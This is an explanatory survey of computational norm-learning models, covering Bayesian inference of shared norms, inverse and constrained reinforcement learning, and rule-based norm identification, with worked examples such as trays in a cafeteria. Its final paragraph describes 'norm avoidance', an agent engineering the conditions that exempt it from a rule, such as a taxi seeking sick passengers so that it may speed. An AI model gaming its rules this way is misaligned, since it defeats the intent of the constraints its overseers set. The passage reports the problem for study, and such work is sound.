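# Computational models of norm learning and whether they treat norms as distinct from preferences

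## What a norm-learning model does

Norm learning is how a newcomer to a group works out the group's unwritten rules from its members' behaviour. The newcomer may be a person, a robot or a software agent (a program that chooses its own actions). Computer scientists build models of norm learning because they want machines that can work in a hospital or on a road without an engineer writing down every local custom in advance. Cognitive scientists build them to explain how people learn norms. Both kinds of model take observations of behaviour, and often of punishment, and turn them into beliefs about what the group accepts.

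A norm is a group's shared standard of which behaviour is acceptable and which is not. A preference, or desire, is what one individual wants. People usually act on both at once, but an onlooker sees only the action.

### A newcomer in a cafeteria

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a traveller who walks into a cafeteria in a country she knows little about. There is a tray rack at the far end of the room, but no sign saying who should use it. One diner carries his tray to the rack. A second leaves her tray on the table and heads for the door, and a third stops her and scolds her loudly. Tan and Ong also built an experiment around returned trays.

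After the first diner, the traveller knows little. Walking across a room takes effort, so the diner had some reason to do it, but he may simply like a tidy table. The second diner's behaviour is evidence against a rule, although she may know the rule and not care about it, or be a visitor herself. The scolding is the most informative of the three events. The third diner may also just hate mess, but a common rule would explain both his anger and the first diner's walk. Without a rule, the traveller has to suppose that two strangers happen to have strong feelings about trays. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a proposal for designing AI systems and institutions together, applies the same idea to machines, suggesting that agents find norms by looking for "collective behavior unexplained by individual desires".

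Her conclusions about the place also stay useful longer than her conclusions about the people. If she decides that people here return their trays, she can use that tomorrow among diners she has never seen, whereas deciding that the first diner is tidy helps her only when she meets him again.

### Norms, habits and conventions

Plenty of behaviour is common in a group without being a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of eating, sleeping and breathing. These are mere statistical regularities, which biology explains, and people do them without having to consider what others do.

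Habits are closer to norms. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) tells the two apart by asking whether a person would carry on if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri brushes her teeth every morning and would do so even if no one else did, because she finds it sanitary and likes the taste of mint toothpaste. The brushing is a habit, and the liking for mint is a preference. A whole city can share a habit. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would be somewhat surprised to see a neighbour without one, but each of them has a reason to wear a coat that doesn't depend on what the others do.

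Driving on the right is different because it is a convention, and an American driver who found everyone else on the left would switch. The philosopher David Lewis analysed conventions in 1969 as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems, where people do well by matching their actions and could match them in more than one way. Conventions sustain themselves because anyone who departs from one mostly hurts themselves. In Bicchieri's example, a trader who gets the hand signals wrong on a stock exchange floor loses the deal, but nobody blames her.

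A norm also depends on what others do, but following it often goes against a person's narrow interest. Leaving the tray, for example, is less work than returning it. On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it if they believe two things: that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. The punishment can be anything from gossip to exclusion, and some norms carry none. The definition doesn't require the rule to be useful. Groups enforce some rules that bring nobody any direct benefit, which researchers call "silly rules".

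These distinctions are less clear than the examples suggest. Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, object that Lewis left out an essential part of convention, which is that people think others *should* conform. Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms, because people usually disapprove when they see someone flout one. The same behaviour can also fall into different categories in different groups. Bicchieri compares an office where people dress down on Fridays, and where nobody minds a colleague in a suit, with a Los Angeles gang that punishes members who break its dress code. Observing what people wear would not be enough to distinguish the two cases.

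Norms are hard to learn by watching because what separates a norm from a habit is what people expect of each other, and expectations can't be observed directly. Prohibitions are especially hard to learn when everyone obeys them. If nobody stares at strangers, a newcomer cannot tell whether a rule forbids it or people simply don't want to. People also sometimes avoid the situations in which they would have to obey a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a group of starving hunter-gatherers, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no one could offer help and create a debt. They were avoiding a norm of returning favours, and a learner who counted returned favours would have found very few.

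Psychologists draw a related distinction between the descriptive norm (what most people do) and the injunctive norm (what most people approve or disapprove of). The two are easy to confuse because they usually coincide, so Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, studied a setting where they differed. They put handbills on car windscreens in a hospital parking garage with no rubbish bins, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. When the researchers had covered the floor in litter beforehand, 41% of the visitors threw the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when they had cleaned the floor. The gap grew to 54% against 6% when an accomplice drew attention to the floor by dropping a handbill in front of the visitor. Public disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, so anyone who inferred the rule from the state of the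 floor would have got it wrong in the littered garage.

The standard in the cafeteria, if there is one, is injunctive, which is the kind most norm-learning models are designed to learn. Tan and Ong leave descriptive norms out of their model, reasoning that a learner can pick up a statistical regularity directly by observation.

### States, actions, rewards and other agents

Researchers describe the cafeteria in terms of states, actions and rewards so that a computer can work with it. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including who is sitting where and which trays are in the rack. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as carrying a tray, speaking or waiting. A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome, and the agent tries to maximize the total over time. If a diner gets −2 for walking to the rack and +3 for a clear table, he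 will return his tray, but he will leave it if the clear table is worth only +1.

The usual model of several interacting agents is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) give the standard definition in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. At each step, every agent *i* chooses an action *a*ᵢ. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state *s*′, given the current state *s* and all the agents' actions. Each agent has its own reward function, *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *s*′), which Oldenburg and Tan treat as representing that agent's desires. A discount factor, the same for all agents, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and actions.

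The agents in such a game all move at once. For strict turn-taking, as in chess, the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the extensive-form game instead. A Markov game can still represent a sequence like the one in the cafeteria, because the scolding comes at a later step, in a state where the tray has been abandoned on the table.

A plain Markov game has a transition function, which specifies what is possible, and reward functions, which specify what each agent wants, but no component that specifies what the group permits. To include norms, a modeller must either build them into the rewards or add a new component. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept permission separate from possibility in *NormGym*, a test in which a software agent joins a simulated community with a hidden rule. An agent in NormGym can physically make a forbidden move and is publicly sanctioned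 afterwards, so the newcomer cannot discover the rule by testing which moves are possible.

### Working back from behaviour to its causes

The traveller sees actions and wants to know what lies behind them. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for this. It combines how likely she thought a norm was beforehand with how well the norm would explain what she has just seen:

P(norm | tray returned) = P(tray returned | norm) × P(norm) ÷ P(tray returned)

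The vertical bar means "given". Suppose she starts with a 50% belief that there is a norm, and thinks that 80% of diners would return their trays if there were one and 30% would if there weren't. The overall chance of seeing a tray returned is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. After she sees the first diner return a tray, her belief in the norm rises to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.55, or about 73%.

She can repeat the step for the other two diners. If 20% of people would leave a tray when there is a norm and 70% would when there is not, the second diner lowers her estimate to about 43%. If 30% of onlookers would scold an offender under a norm and only 2% would without one, the scolding then raises it to 92%. That result depends heavily on the 2%. If she thinks the country is full of people who cannot stand mess, and puts the chance of a scolding without a norm at 15%, she ends at about 60%. Bayes' rule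 determines how she should combine these probabilities, which come from her assumptions about people or, in a computer model, from the modeller.

She can also use the same observation to infer whether the first diner likes returning trays. Suppose that one person in four does. Without a norm, people who like it return their trays 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time, which averages to the 30% above. With a norm, the figures are 95% and 75%, which average to the 80%. When the first diner returns his tray, her belief that he likes doing so rises from 25% to 42%, and her belief in the norm rises to 73%. If a waiter then tells her that the norm does exist, her belief that the diner likes returning trays falls to 30%, because she no longer needs his tastes to explain why he returned his tray. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away".

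Tan and Ong's model works along these lines. It is a Bayesian theory of mind model, a type that infers the beliefs and desires that would explain people's actions. A close relative is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Tan and Ong add a hidden cause that several people share. The traveller has to estimate each diner's own liking for trays separately, but the norm is the same for all of them, so she can pool the evidence from three strangers, even though one was eating, one was leaving and one was shouting.

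### Four questions to put to a model

Models of norm learning can look alike from the outside and still make very different assumptions. Four questions bring most of the differences out:

1. Does the model contain a variable for the norm?
2. Does the whole group share that variable, or does each agent have its own?
3. What evidence changes it?
4. How does it affect action?

A norm variable here means a quantity that can change while everyone's desires stay the same. The traveller's calculation includes one. A model made only of individual reward functions cannot distinguish a cafeteria where people return trays because of a rule from one where they all happen to enjoy returning them, because it has no such variable.

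In Oldenburg and Tan's model, every agent assumes that one set of norms applies to everybody, but each has its own beliefs about what those norms are, and these beliefs can differ. The assumption makes learning fast because anyone's behavior is evidence about the norms. It can also mislead. If the first diner works in the cafeteria and only staff have to clear the tables, an agent that treats him as a guest will infer the wrong norm unless the model allows for rules that apply to particular roles.

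Some models learn from both quiet compliance and open violation. Others learn only from sanctions, so they learn nothing from watching someone quietly comply. The newcomer in Li and colleagues' model learns from both compliance and sanctions. Compliant behaviour narrows down the possible rules, while a sanction directly indicates a move the community forbids.

Finally, the model has to specify what the traveller does when she has finished eating. One option, which Oldenburg and Tan use for their agents, is to subtract a penalty for breaking the norm from her reward, weighted by how strongly she believes in the norm. Suppose walking to the rack lowers her reward by 2 and breaking a norm would lower it by 4. At 43% belief, the expected penalty for leaving the tray is about 1.7, so she leaves it. At 92%, it is about 3.7, so she makes the walk. She might instead care only about being scolded,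 in which case she has no reason to return the tray when the room is empty. Or the norm may change her desires, so that after a week in the country she wants to return it.

Existing models answer these questions differently. Some infer only preferences, and treat what people regularly do as a sign of what they want. Some infer only rules, and do not represent what anyone wants, while others try to infer both from the same behaviour. Still others define norms by punishment, an idea older than the current software. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the political scientist Robert Axelrod held in 1986 that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who do not. On that definition, returning trays is a norm in the cafeteria if people usually do it and scold those who don't, and the third diner's motives hardly matter.

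## Learning norms as part of a reward function

A robot may be able to cross a busy hospital lobby politely without the concept of a norm. If it observes that people go out of their way to avoid brushing past strangers, it could infer a reward function in which passing close to someone reduces the reward. If people queue at the reception desk, it could infer one in which joining the back of the line brings a higher reward than walking to the front. A robot that maximizes those rewards will keep its distance and wait its turn without representing that people *ought* to do these things, and other visitors would have trouble detecting this from its behavior.

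There is a good case for representing norms only as part of a reward function. A single function covers everything that affects how people walk, from fatigue to manners, so the model doesn't need to separate norms from preferences. It also handles exceptions without an additional mechanism. In a narrow corridor, the penalty for squeezing past someone can be smaller than the penalty for never arriving, in which case the robot will squeeze past.

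Engineers also learn norms this way because they find manners hard to write down. In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau wanted a robotic wheelchair to move acceptably through a shopping centre. They argue that defining a suitable cost function by hand is very difficult, and that it is easier to infer one from a human driver, who already has a sense of what is acceptable. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) similarly argues that a designer who writes the reward function has to make unproven assumptions about what counts as social.

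### From paths to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with trajectories, which are records of the states people passed through and the actions they took. In the lobby, a trajectory is one person's path from the door to the lift. The programmer chooses features, which are numbers that describe a path, such as how long it took or how close it came to other people. Each feature has a weight, and the reward for a path is the weighted sum of its features. The algorithm estimates the weights from the trajectories.

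To do that, it needs an assumption that links costs to behaviour. The usual one is that people are more likely to take cheaper paths, but don't always take the cheapest:

P(path) = exp(−cost of path) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all the available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a stranger is standing in a corridor. The straight path passes close to the stranger, and a curved path that avoids this is a metre longer. Each metre walked carries a penalty of 1, and three quarters of people take the curved path. Odds of three to one correspond to a difference in total penalty of about 1.1, because exp(1.1) is about 3. The curved path's extra metre adds a penalty of 1, so the penalty for passing close to the stranger must be about 2.1.

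With many features, the learner finds the weights by trial and error. If it starts with a penalty of only 1 for passing close, the two paths have equal total penalties, and the model predicts that half of all walkers will pass close. Only a quarter do, so the learner raises the weight. It keeps adjusting the weights until the model's average for each feature matches the average in the recordings.

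Matching the averages still leaves ambiguity, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the extreme case of a reward that is always zero, which makes every way of behaving optimal. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues dealt with the ambiguity by choosing, among the probability distributions that match the averages, the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. The exponential formula above follows from that choice.

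### Robots that walk like people

Roboticists call navigation that complies with people's social norms "socially compliant", and inverse reinforcement learning became a common way to achieve it. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues used it to model how pedestrians get around each other in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They recorded four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 metres. The participants memorized newspaper articles posted around the room and moved to the next one at a signal, so they kept getting in each other's way without thinking much about how they walked. The researchers also used recordings from a hotel entrance.

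Some of the features describe comfort and effort: travel time, speed, acceleration, and distance from walls and other people. Others describe choices between distinct options, such as which side two people pass each other on, or whether someone walks through the middle of a group. Kretzschmar and colleagues write that the model can learn "cultural preferences of passing on a specific side" and how acceptable it is to split up a group.

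Passing on the right is arguably a convention, and not barging through a group is arguably a norm, but this model represents each as a weight on a feature, just as it represents the dislike of sudden acceleration. The convention is separate in a loose sense, since an engineer could reverse the passing-side weight without changing the others. But the learner has no way to represent that this weight describes an arrangement among people, while the acceleration weight describes each person's comfort.

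The model jointly predicts the paths of everyone in an encounter, including the robot, and the robot then follows the path predicted for it. In one trial, a robotic wheelchair predicted that an oncoming pedestrian would go around an obstacle on one side. When the pedestrian kept heading for the other side, the wheelchair updated its prediction and gave way.

To test the model, Kretzschmar and colleagues showed ten people animations of real and computed paths. The viewers judged 68% of the model's paths to be human, compared with 35% for an older method that treats pedestrians as pushed and pulled by forces. They judged 79% of the real paths to be human. These results are good evidence that the model produces humanlike movement, but only indirect evidence that it follows norms, since nobody asked the viewers whether any of the walkers were rude. Kim and Pineau also openly use human likeness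 as a substitute for following norms, counting a path as socially adaptive if it resembles the one a human would plan in similar conditions.

Later work mostly made the reward function more flexible. In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it on a large public dataset of pedestrian paths. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops this approach further.

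### A challenge from a crossing game

Yang, Liu and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* that neither rewards nor demonstrations can fully reveal the norms behind human coordination. They list inverse reinforcement learning among the methods that fall short.

Their evidence comes from a simple video game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, both heading for the same crossing, and all they can do is change speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first across gets another 50. A collision wipes out both scores and costs the car's player 100 points and the pedestrian's player 150. The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds between human players, 96 people in all, and compared the rounds that went well with those that went badly. They found three differences, which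 they call principles underlying human social norms:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good rounds it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured this by training a network to predict the outcome and adding up its uncertainty over the round.
- **Value alignment.** One player pushes ahead while the other yields. Each player gets an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), and in good rounds the two angles add up to about 90°.
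- **Advantage awareness.** The player who starts closer or faster tends to go first, and the car, which has less to lose in a collision, can be more assertive.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into a prompt for large language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under different prompts. Another 24 people then played against the copies. When the copy was trained on decisions made under the norm prompt, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a plain-prompt copy, and 43% higher than when humans played each other. The human partners also benefited.

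Some of that gain has little to do with norms. The norm prompt did only 12% better than a prompt that told the model to fear collisions. It also came with running calculations of the uncertainty and the two angles, which the other prompts lacked.

The study also uses "norm" loosely. Its abstract describes norms as shared tacit expectations, but the three principles are properties of successful rounds. The game has no onlookers who could disapprove of a pushy driver, and the analysis doesn't establish that players thought anyone *should* yield. Most of what the study found looks more like skill at coordinating than a standard of acceptable behaviour.

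Yang and colleagues' study does not show that a norm has to be separate from the reward function. Networks trained to imitate the human players did worse than the one with the norm prompt, and the network trained only on the best rounds did worse than those trained on a wider range, perhaps because its training data included no recoveries from a bad start. But imitation copies actions without inferring a reward, and the study did not test inverse reinforcement learning. It did include two agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, one on the task reward alone and one with added penalties for unpredictability and for angles that don't sum to 90°. The second agent's estimated collision probability fell to about 0.05 in training, compared with 0.15 for the first, and it got the highest scores in a tournament of ten programs. The principles behind these penalties therefore worked as part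 of a reward function, but it is unclear how much they contributed, because the second agent's reward also put twice as much weight on collision risk and counted the other player's expected score.

### Holding the reward fixed and inferring what is forbidden

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning partly separates norms from the reward function. The learner takes the reward function as known and infers constraints, which are states or actions that the people it observes must avoid.

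Suppose two routes lead across a park. The short one costs 2 and the long one costs 4. With the exponential formula, the chance that a walker takes the short route is:

P(short) = exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.88

The learner now observes ten walkers all taking the long route. Each had a 12% chance of doing so, so the probability that all ten would is about 6 in ten billion. If the short route is forbidden, that probability is 1. The learner therefore infers that the short route is forbidden, although a strong enough dislike of it would predict the same walks almost as well.

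Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into a general method. It searches for the constraint that rules out the most paths people would otherwise have taken, without ruling out any they did take. Without a stopping rule, the search would forbid everything the learner hasn't seen, so the method adds one constraint at a time and stops when the next would barely improve the fit. It also misses bans on things nobody would do anyway. In a simulated grid, it didn't detect that a diagonal move was forbidden, because the move was almost useless for reaching the goal.

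They also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They learned the reward by applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to walks through the empty space. The method then inferred the obstacle from how people's paths changed, but it also inferred three constraints that didn't exist. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) later extended the approach to settings where actions have uncertain results.

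In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) made constraint inference work for simulated robots with many joints, using a neural network to judge which states and actions are allowed. They describe most tasks as combining a "do this", which is easy to write as a reward, with a "do not do that", which is harder. In their example, an expert takes the longer of two bridges because a lion is on the shorter one. A learner that knows only the reward would walk into the lion, but one that notices the expert's detour can infer that it should avoid the shorter bridge without knowing why.

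This separation is useful when the constraint has to apply to other agents, as a speed limit applies to every vehicle wherever the driver is going. Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a four-legged robot, a boundary it must not cross. They then applied the constraint to a robot with a different body and goal, and to a copy of the first robot with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two comparison methods prevented violations but forbade so much that the robots could hardly do their tasks.

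A constraint of this kind is still broader than a norm. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both count as constraints, and the method can't distinguish the legal limit from the physical one. It enforces both by removing the forbidden actions from the agent's options. An agent with a hard constraint therefore can't break the rule, unlike the newcomer in Li and colleagues' NormGym.

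### What the learner takes for granted

All of these methods require someone to choose what information the learner receives. Kim and Pineau's wheelchair used four features: the crowd's density, speed and direction, and the distance to the goal. It could learn to avoid a dense crowd, but not to avoid passing between two people who are talking. A neural network can combine its inputs in more complicated ways, but it still can't use information that is missing from them.

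The methods also assume that the people being observed are good at getting what they want. The exponential formula allows for random mistakes, but if a misleading sign sends everyone on the long route, the learner will infer that they prefer it or that something forbids the short one. Scobee and Sastry's method makes no allowance for violations. If nine walkers take the long route and one takes the short one, it rules out a ban on the short route, because a ban would have made the tenth walk impossible. The method is therefore poorly suited to learning norms, which people often break.

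Finally, the learner usually assumes that everyone shares one reward function. Kretzschmar and colleagues fit a single set of weights to all their pedestrians, so a group of shy and pushy people would appear moderately polite. In the park example, inferring a ban depends on the long route reducing every walker's reward by 4. If all ten were out for the exercise and it reduced their reward by only 1, the chance that they would all take it without a ban would be about 4%, instead of 6 in ten billion.

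## Learning norms as explicit rules, without a model of desire

Researchers in robotics and multi-agent systems (the study of interacting software agents) have also tried to build systems that learn norms directly as rules. These systems produce statements such as "in a library, yelling is forbidden" instead of weights in a reward function, and most don't estimate what anyone wants.

The rules are usually written in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gives the standard notation, in which O*p* means that *p* is obligatory, F*p* that it is forbidden and P*p* that it is permitted. Each can be used to define the other two, because an action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. A condition ties the rule to a context, so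 F(talking | library) forbids talking in a library but does not apply in bars.

### The case for explicit rules

People can inspect an explicit rule. If a robot refuses to answer a question in a library, a librarian can find the rule responsible, object that it shouldn't apply at the enquiry desk, and have an engineer change it. This is much harder with a table of reward weights. Engineers can also check a plan against the rule before the robot acts. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) use norms this way to guide a planner, with guard rails that adapt as the norms change. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) make the stronger claim that people and AI systems need explicit norms for moral reasoning and even for basic social coordination.

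Rules can also refer to the past. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a robot that should care for a patient once the patient consents, and until they withdraw consent. The patient signals only occasionally, so the robot has to act on the latest signal. Temporal logic can express this rule directly because it adds terms such as "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Kasenberg and colleagues tested an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on demonstrations of this behaviour. In each of 500 trials, it did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of time steps.

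They attribute the failure to a lack of memory, since the algorithm's reward depends only on the current state. But the state in their test records whether the robot has just given care, so a robot could follow the norm by repeating its last action until a new signal arrives. The algorithm couldn't find this policy because it attached rewards to states alone, which in this setup makes the same action best in every state, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks.

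They are more convincing in answering the obvious objection that a designer could always add the missing history to the state. The designer would first have to know which part of the history matters, which is almost the same as knowing the norm.

### Belief and plausibility in a library

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, attach a measure of uncertainty to each rule. In slightly simplified notation, their norms look like this:

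D(A | C), [α, β]

D is one of the three deontic operators (obligatory, forbidden or permitted), C is a context, and A is an action or a state. The two numbers range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the evidence supports the norm. In an example set in a library, the obligation to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], which indicates strong support. The prohibition on talking has [0.3, 0.6], which indicates little evidence either way.

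The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory but lets a learner leave some of its belief uncommitted. Suppose a newcomer has some evidence about whether talking is forbidden in the library. She gives a weight, or mass, of 0.6 to "forbidden" and 0.1 to "not forbidden". The masses must add up to 1, and the remaining 0.3 supports neither answer over the other, perhaps because she saw people whispering and couldn't tell whether anyone minded.

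Her *belief* that talking is forbidden is the mass that directly supports it, 0.6. The *plausibility* of that statement is all the mass that doesn't contradict it, 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. This gives the interval [0.6, 0.9]. The interval for the opposite statement, that talking is permitted, is [0.1, 0.4].

A single probability would not distinguish ignorance from disagreement. A newcomer who has seen nothing and someone who has heard from a great many people, evenly split, might both give the probability as 50%, but the newcomer's interval is [0, 1] and the other person's is close to [0.5, 0.5].

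The algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues takes one witness at a time and averages the old interval with the new evidence:

new belief = *p*₁ × old belief + *p*₂ × belief given this witness

The formula for plausibility has the same form, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ add up to 1. In both formulas, the last term is 1 if a witness clearly supports the norm and 0 if the witness clearly rejects it. Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1. A witness who says that talking is forbidden moves the newcomer's interval from [0.6, 0.9] to [0.64, 0.91]. If the next witness says that it isn't forbidden, the interval becomes about [0.58, 0.82]. The interval narrows both times, even though the witnesses disagree.

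Because the method averages evidence, it can handle witnesses who contradict each other, even when both are completely certain. Dempster's original rule for combining evidence fails in that case, because it discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest, and there is nothing left to rescale. The format also allows for different kinds of witness, including signs on the wall, and for different degrees of reliability, so a librarian can count for more than a child running past the shelves.

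Sarathy and colleagues tested the method with judgements from 360 people, who had looked at photographs of everyday scenes and said which actions were permitted there. Two simulated agents learned about six actions from these judgements as they moved from a library into a boardroom. The first agent always knew which room it was in. Its interval for reading in the library, which everyone had said was permitted, was [0.63, 1.0]. For talking there, which 42% had said was permitted, the interval was [0.27, 0.64]. For drinking there, on which there were no data, it stayed at [0, 1].

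The intervals for reading and talking are equally wide, although people agreed about reading but not about talking. With this averaging method, an interval's width depends on how many witnesses the agent has heard and how much weight each is given, while disagreement affects only its position. A narrow interval can also be wrong. The second agent was unsure which room it was in as it approached the boardroom, so it counted some boardroom evidence towards the library. Its final interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the first agent's but excludes the true figure of 0.42.

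The evidence in this test was also easier to interpret than behaviour, because people had answered a direct question about what is permitted. When a learner has only observations, Sarathy and colleagues suggest treating a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing the rule of quiet, but that person may have nothing to say. A learner that treats behaviour as endorsement would also wrongly judge cheating to be permissible, since Olson and Forbus point out that cheating is common although few people would call it permissible.

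### Finding the missing tip

Researchers in multi-agent systems usually call the newcomer's task of working out a group's norms norm identification. Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and colleagues approached it by looking at what happens before a sanction. Prohibitions are fairly simple to identify this way. If agents in a park are repeatedly scolded after dropping litter, littering is the likely cause. Obligations are harder to identify because agents are sanctioned for something they didn't do.

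Their Obligation Norm Inference algorithm, one of many methods that Alcaraz reviews, uses data mining to find the missing event. In a simulated restaurant, the observer might see a customer order, eat, pay and leave, and then see a waiter scold the customer. The algorithm collects such episodes and looks for sequences that often precede a scolding, such as "pay, leave". It then searches the episodes without a scolding for longer versions of those sequences. If it finds "pay, tip, leave", tipping becomes a candidate obligation. The observer then asks another agent whether the candidate is a norm, because the data often fit several candidates.

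The observer singled out tipping 5% of the time when it considered only the last event before a sanction, and 85% of the time when it considered the last five. In another run, the waiters stopped punishing for a while, and the observers dropped the norm from their lists even though some customers still tipped.

Oren and Meneguzzi took the opposite approach in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), first presented in 2013. Their observer watches agents that comply, works out what each agent is trying to do, lists the ways of doing it, and notes which states agents always visit or always avoid. The simplest form of the method assumes that nobody breaks the rules.

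### Weighing compliance against violation

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combined the two kinds of evidence. Savarimuthu and Oren were among the co-authors. Their agents move around a graph, a set of points joined by links, where each point stands for a state and each link for an action. The observer considers every norm that fits one of six patterns:

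- An agent must visit point *n* at some time, or must never visit it.
- From point *c*, an agent must go straight to *n*, or must not go straight there.
- After point *c*, an agent must visit *n* at some later time, or must never visit it again.

The observer compares each candidate with the hypothesis that there are no norms. It keeps the odds between the two and updates them after each trip:

new odds = old odds × P(trip | norm) ÷ P(trip | no norms)

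Cranefield and colleagues use odds because the candidate norms overlap. If there are only two ways out of *c*, forbidding one has the same effect as requiring the other, so the observer can't treat the two norms as competing explanations whose probabilities add up to 1.

Sanctions provide the first part of the evidence. The model allows for people who punish others for private reasons, such as a breach of their own values, and in the experiments this had a 1% chance of happening at each step. Someone had a 99% chance of noticing a real violation and, having noticed it, a 99% chance of punishing it. A violation therefore drew a visible punishment about 98% of the time, compared with 1% for an innocent step. If an agent is punished at a step where it would have broken a candidate norm, the odds of that norm rise about 98-fold.

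The rest of the evidence comes from the agent's choice of route. Suppose four equally good routes lead to an agent's destination, and two of them cross a square. If crossing the square is forbidden and agents ignore the norm 1% of the time, the agent takes each of the other two routes with a probability of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 if there is no norm. Each trip that avoids the square therefore roughly doubles the odds that the norm exists, and ten such trips raise them almost a thousandfold.

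If an agent crosses the square and someone punishes it, the two events almost cancel out. The crossing divides the odds that a norm forbids it by 100, because the observer expects agents to obey norms, and the punishment multiplies those odds by 98. If the observer instead expects agents to ignore the norm 30% of the time, the same two events raise the odds about 29-fold. This fits the experiments, in which sanctions made more difference when violations were more common.

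Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph of 35 points with seven norms. The learner adopted the 18 candidates with the best odds and then planned its own trips. *Precision* is the share of those trips that complied with the real norms, and *recall* is the share of the truly permitted trips that the learner was willing to make. These are the averages, precision first, after the learner had watched 20 trips:

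| Method | 1% violations | 30% violations | 100% violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65% / 96% | 67% / 85% | 57% / 74% |
| Data mining from sanctions | 45% / 5% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| Plan recognition | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The older methods inferred so many restrictions that they rejected nearly every permitted trip. But the comparison favoured the Bayesian method, because the simulated agents chose routes exactly as it assumes and the norms came from its own list of patterns. Even so, about a third of the Bayesian method's trips broke a norm.

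The observer is also given each agent's destination and every route the agent might take from the start, and it assumes that all agents have the same routes available. The model can represent preferences by giving each route a weight for how much agents like it or its cost to them, but the experiments used equal weights. So if agents avoided the square because it was noisy, the observer would still double the odds of a prohibition after each trip.

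Most tests of norm identification use simulated societies like this one. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (2020), Murali and colleagues instead applied a Bayesian method to news records of how countries treat each other. According to Alcaraz, a model that combined norms with probabilities explained the events better than one that used probabilities alone.

### Pinocchio and other recent systems

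Alcaraz has since built rules like these into an agent called π-NoCCHIO. The name refers to Pinocchio, whom Alcaraz treats as an agent that will do anything for a reward. Advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, play the part of Jiminy Cricket. In one experiment, the agent drives a simulated taxi while the advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, a rule against stopping on the road might not apply if someone is standing in front of the taxi.

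This design deliberately separates norms from preferences. Alcaraz criticizes an earlier framework, which he helped to develop, for turning moral judgements into numbers and adding them to the task reward. An agent built that way can break a norm whenever the task reward is high enough, treating the norm as "a negotiable preference". The newer agent still learns about violations through numbers, but it puts compliance ahead of reward, while allowing some compromise.

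The learning part of the pipeline is more limited. An algorithm called ARIA takes records of situations and what someone did in each, and builds a graph of arguments that predicts the decision. It is meant to find exceptions to a norm that someone has already supplied. Alcaraz tested its accuracy on standard classification datasets, including one about whether a car is worth buying, so the results don't show that it can learn a community's customs.

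Explicit exceptions also create a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, where an agent may learn to bring about the conditions that exempt it from a norm. For example, a taxi allowed to speed only when carrying a sick passenger might start looking for sick passengers.

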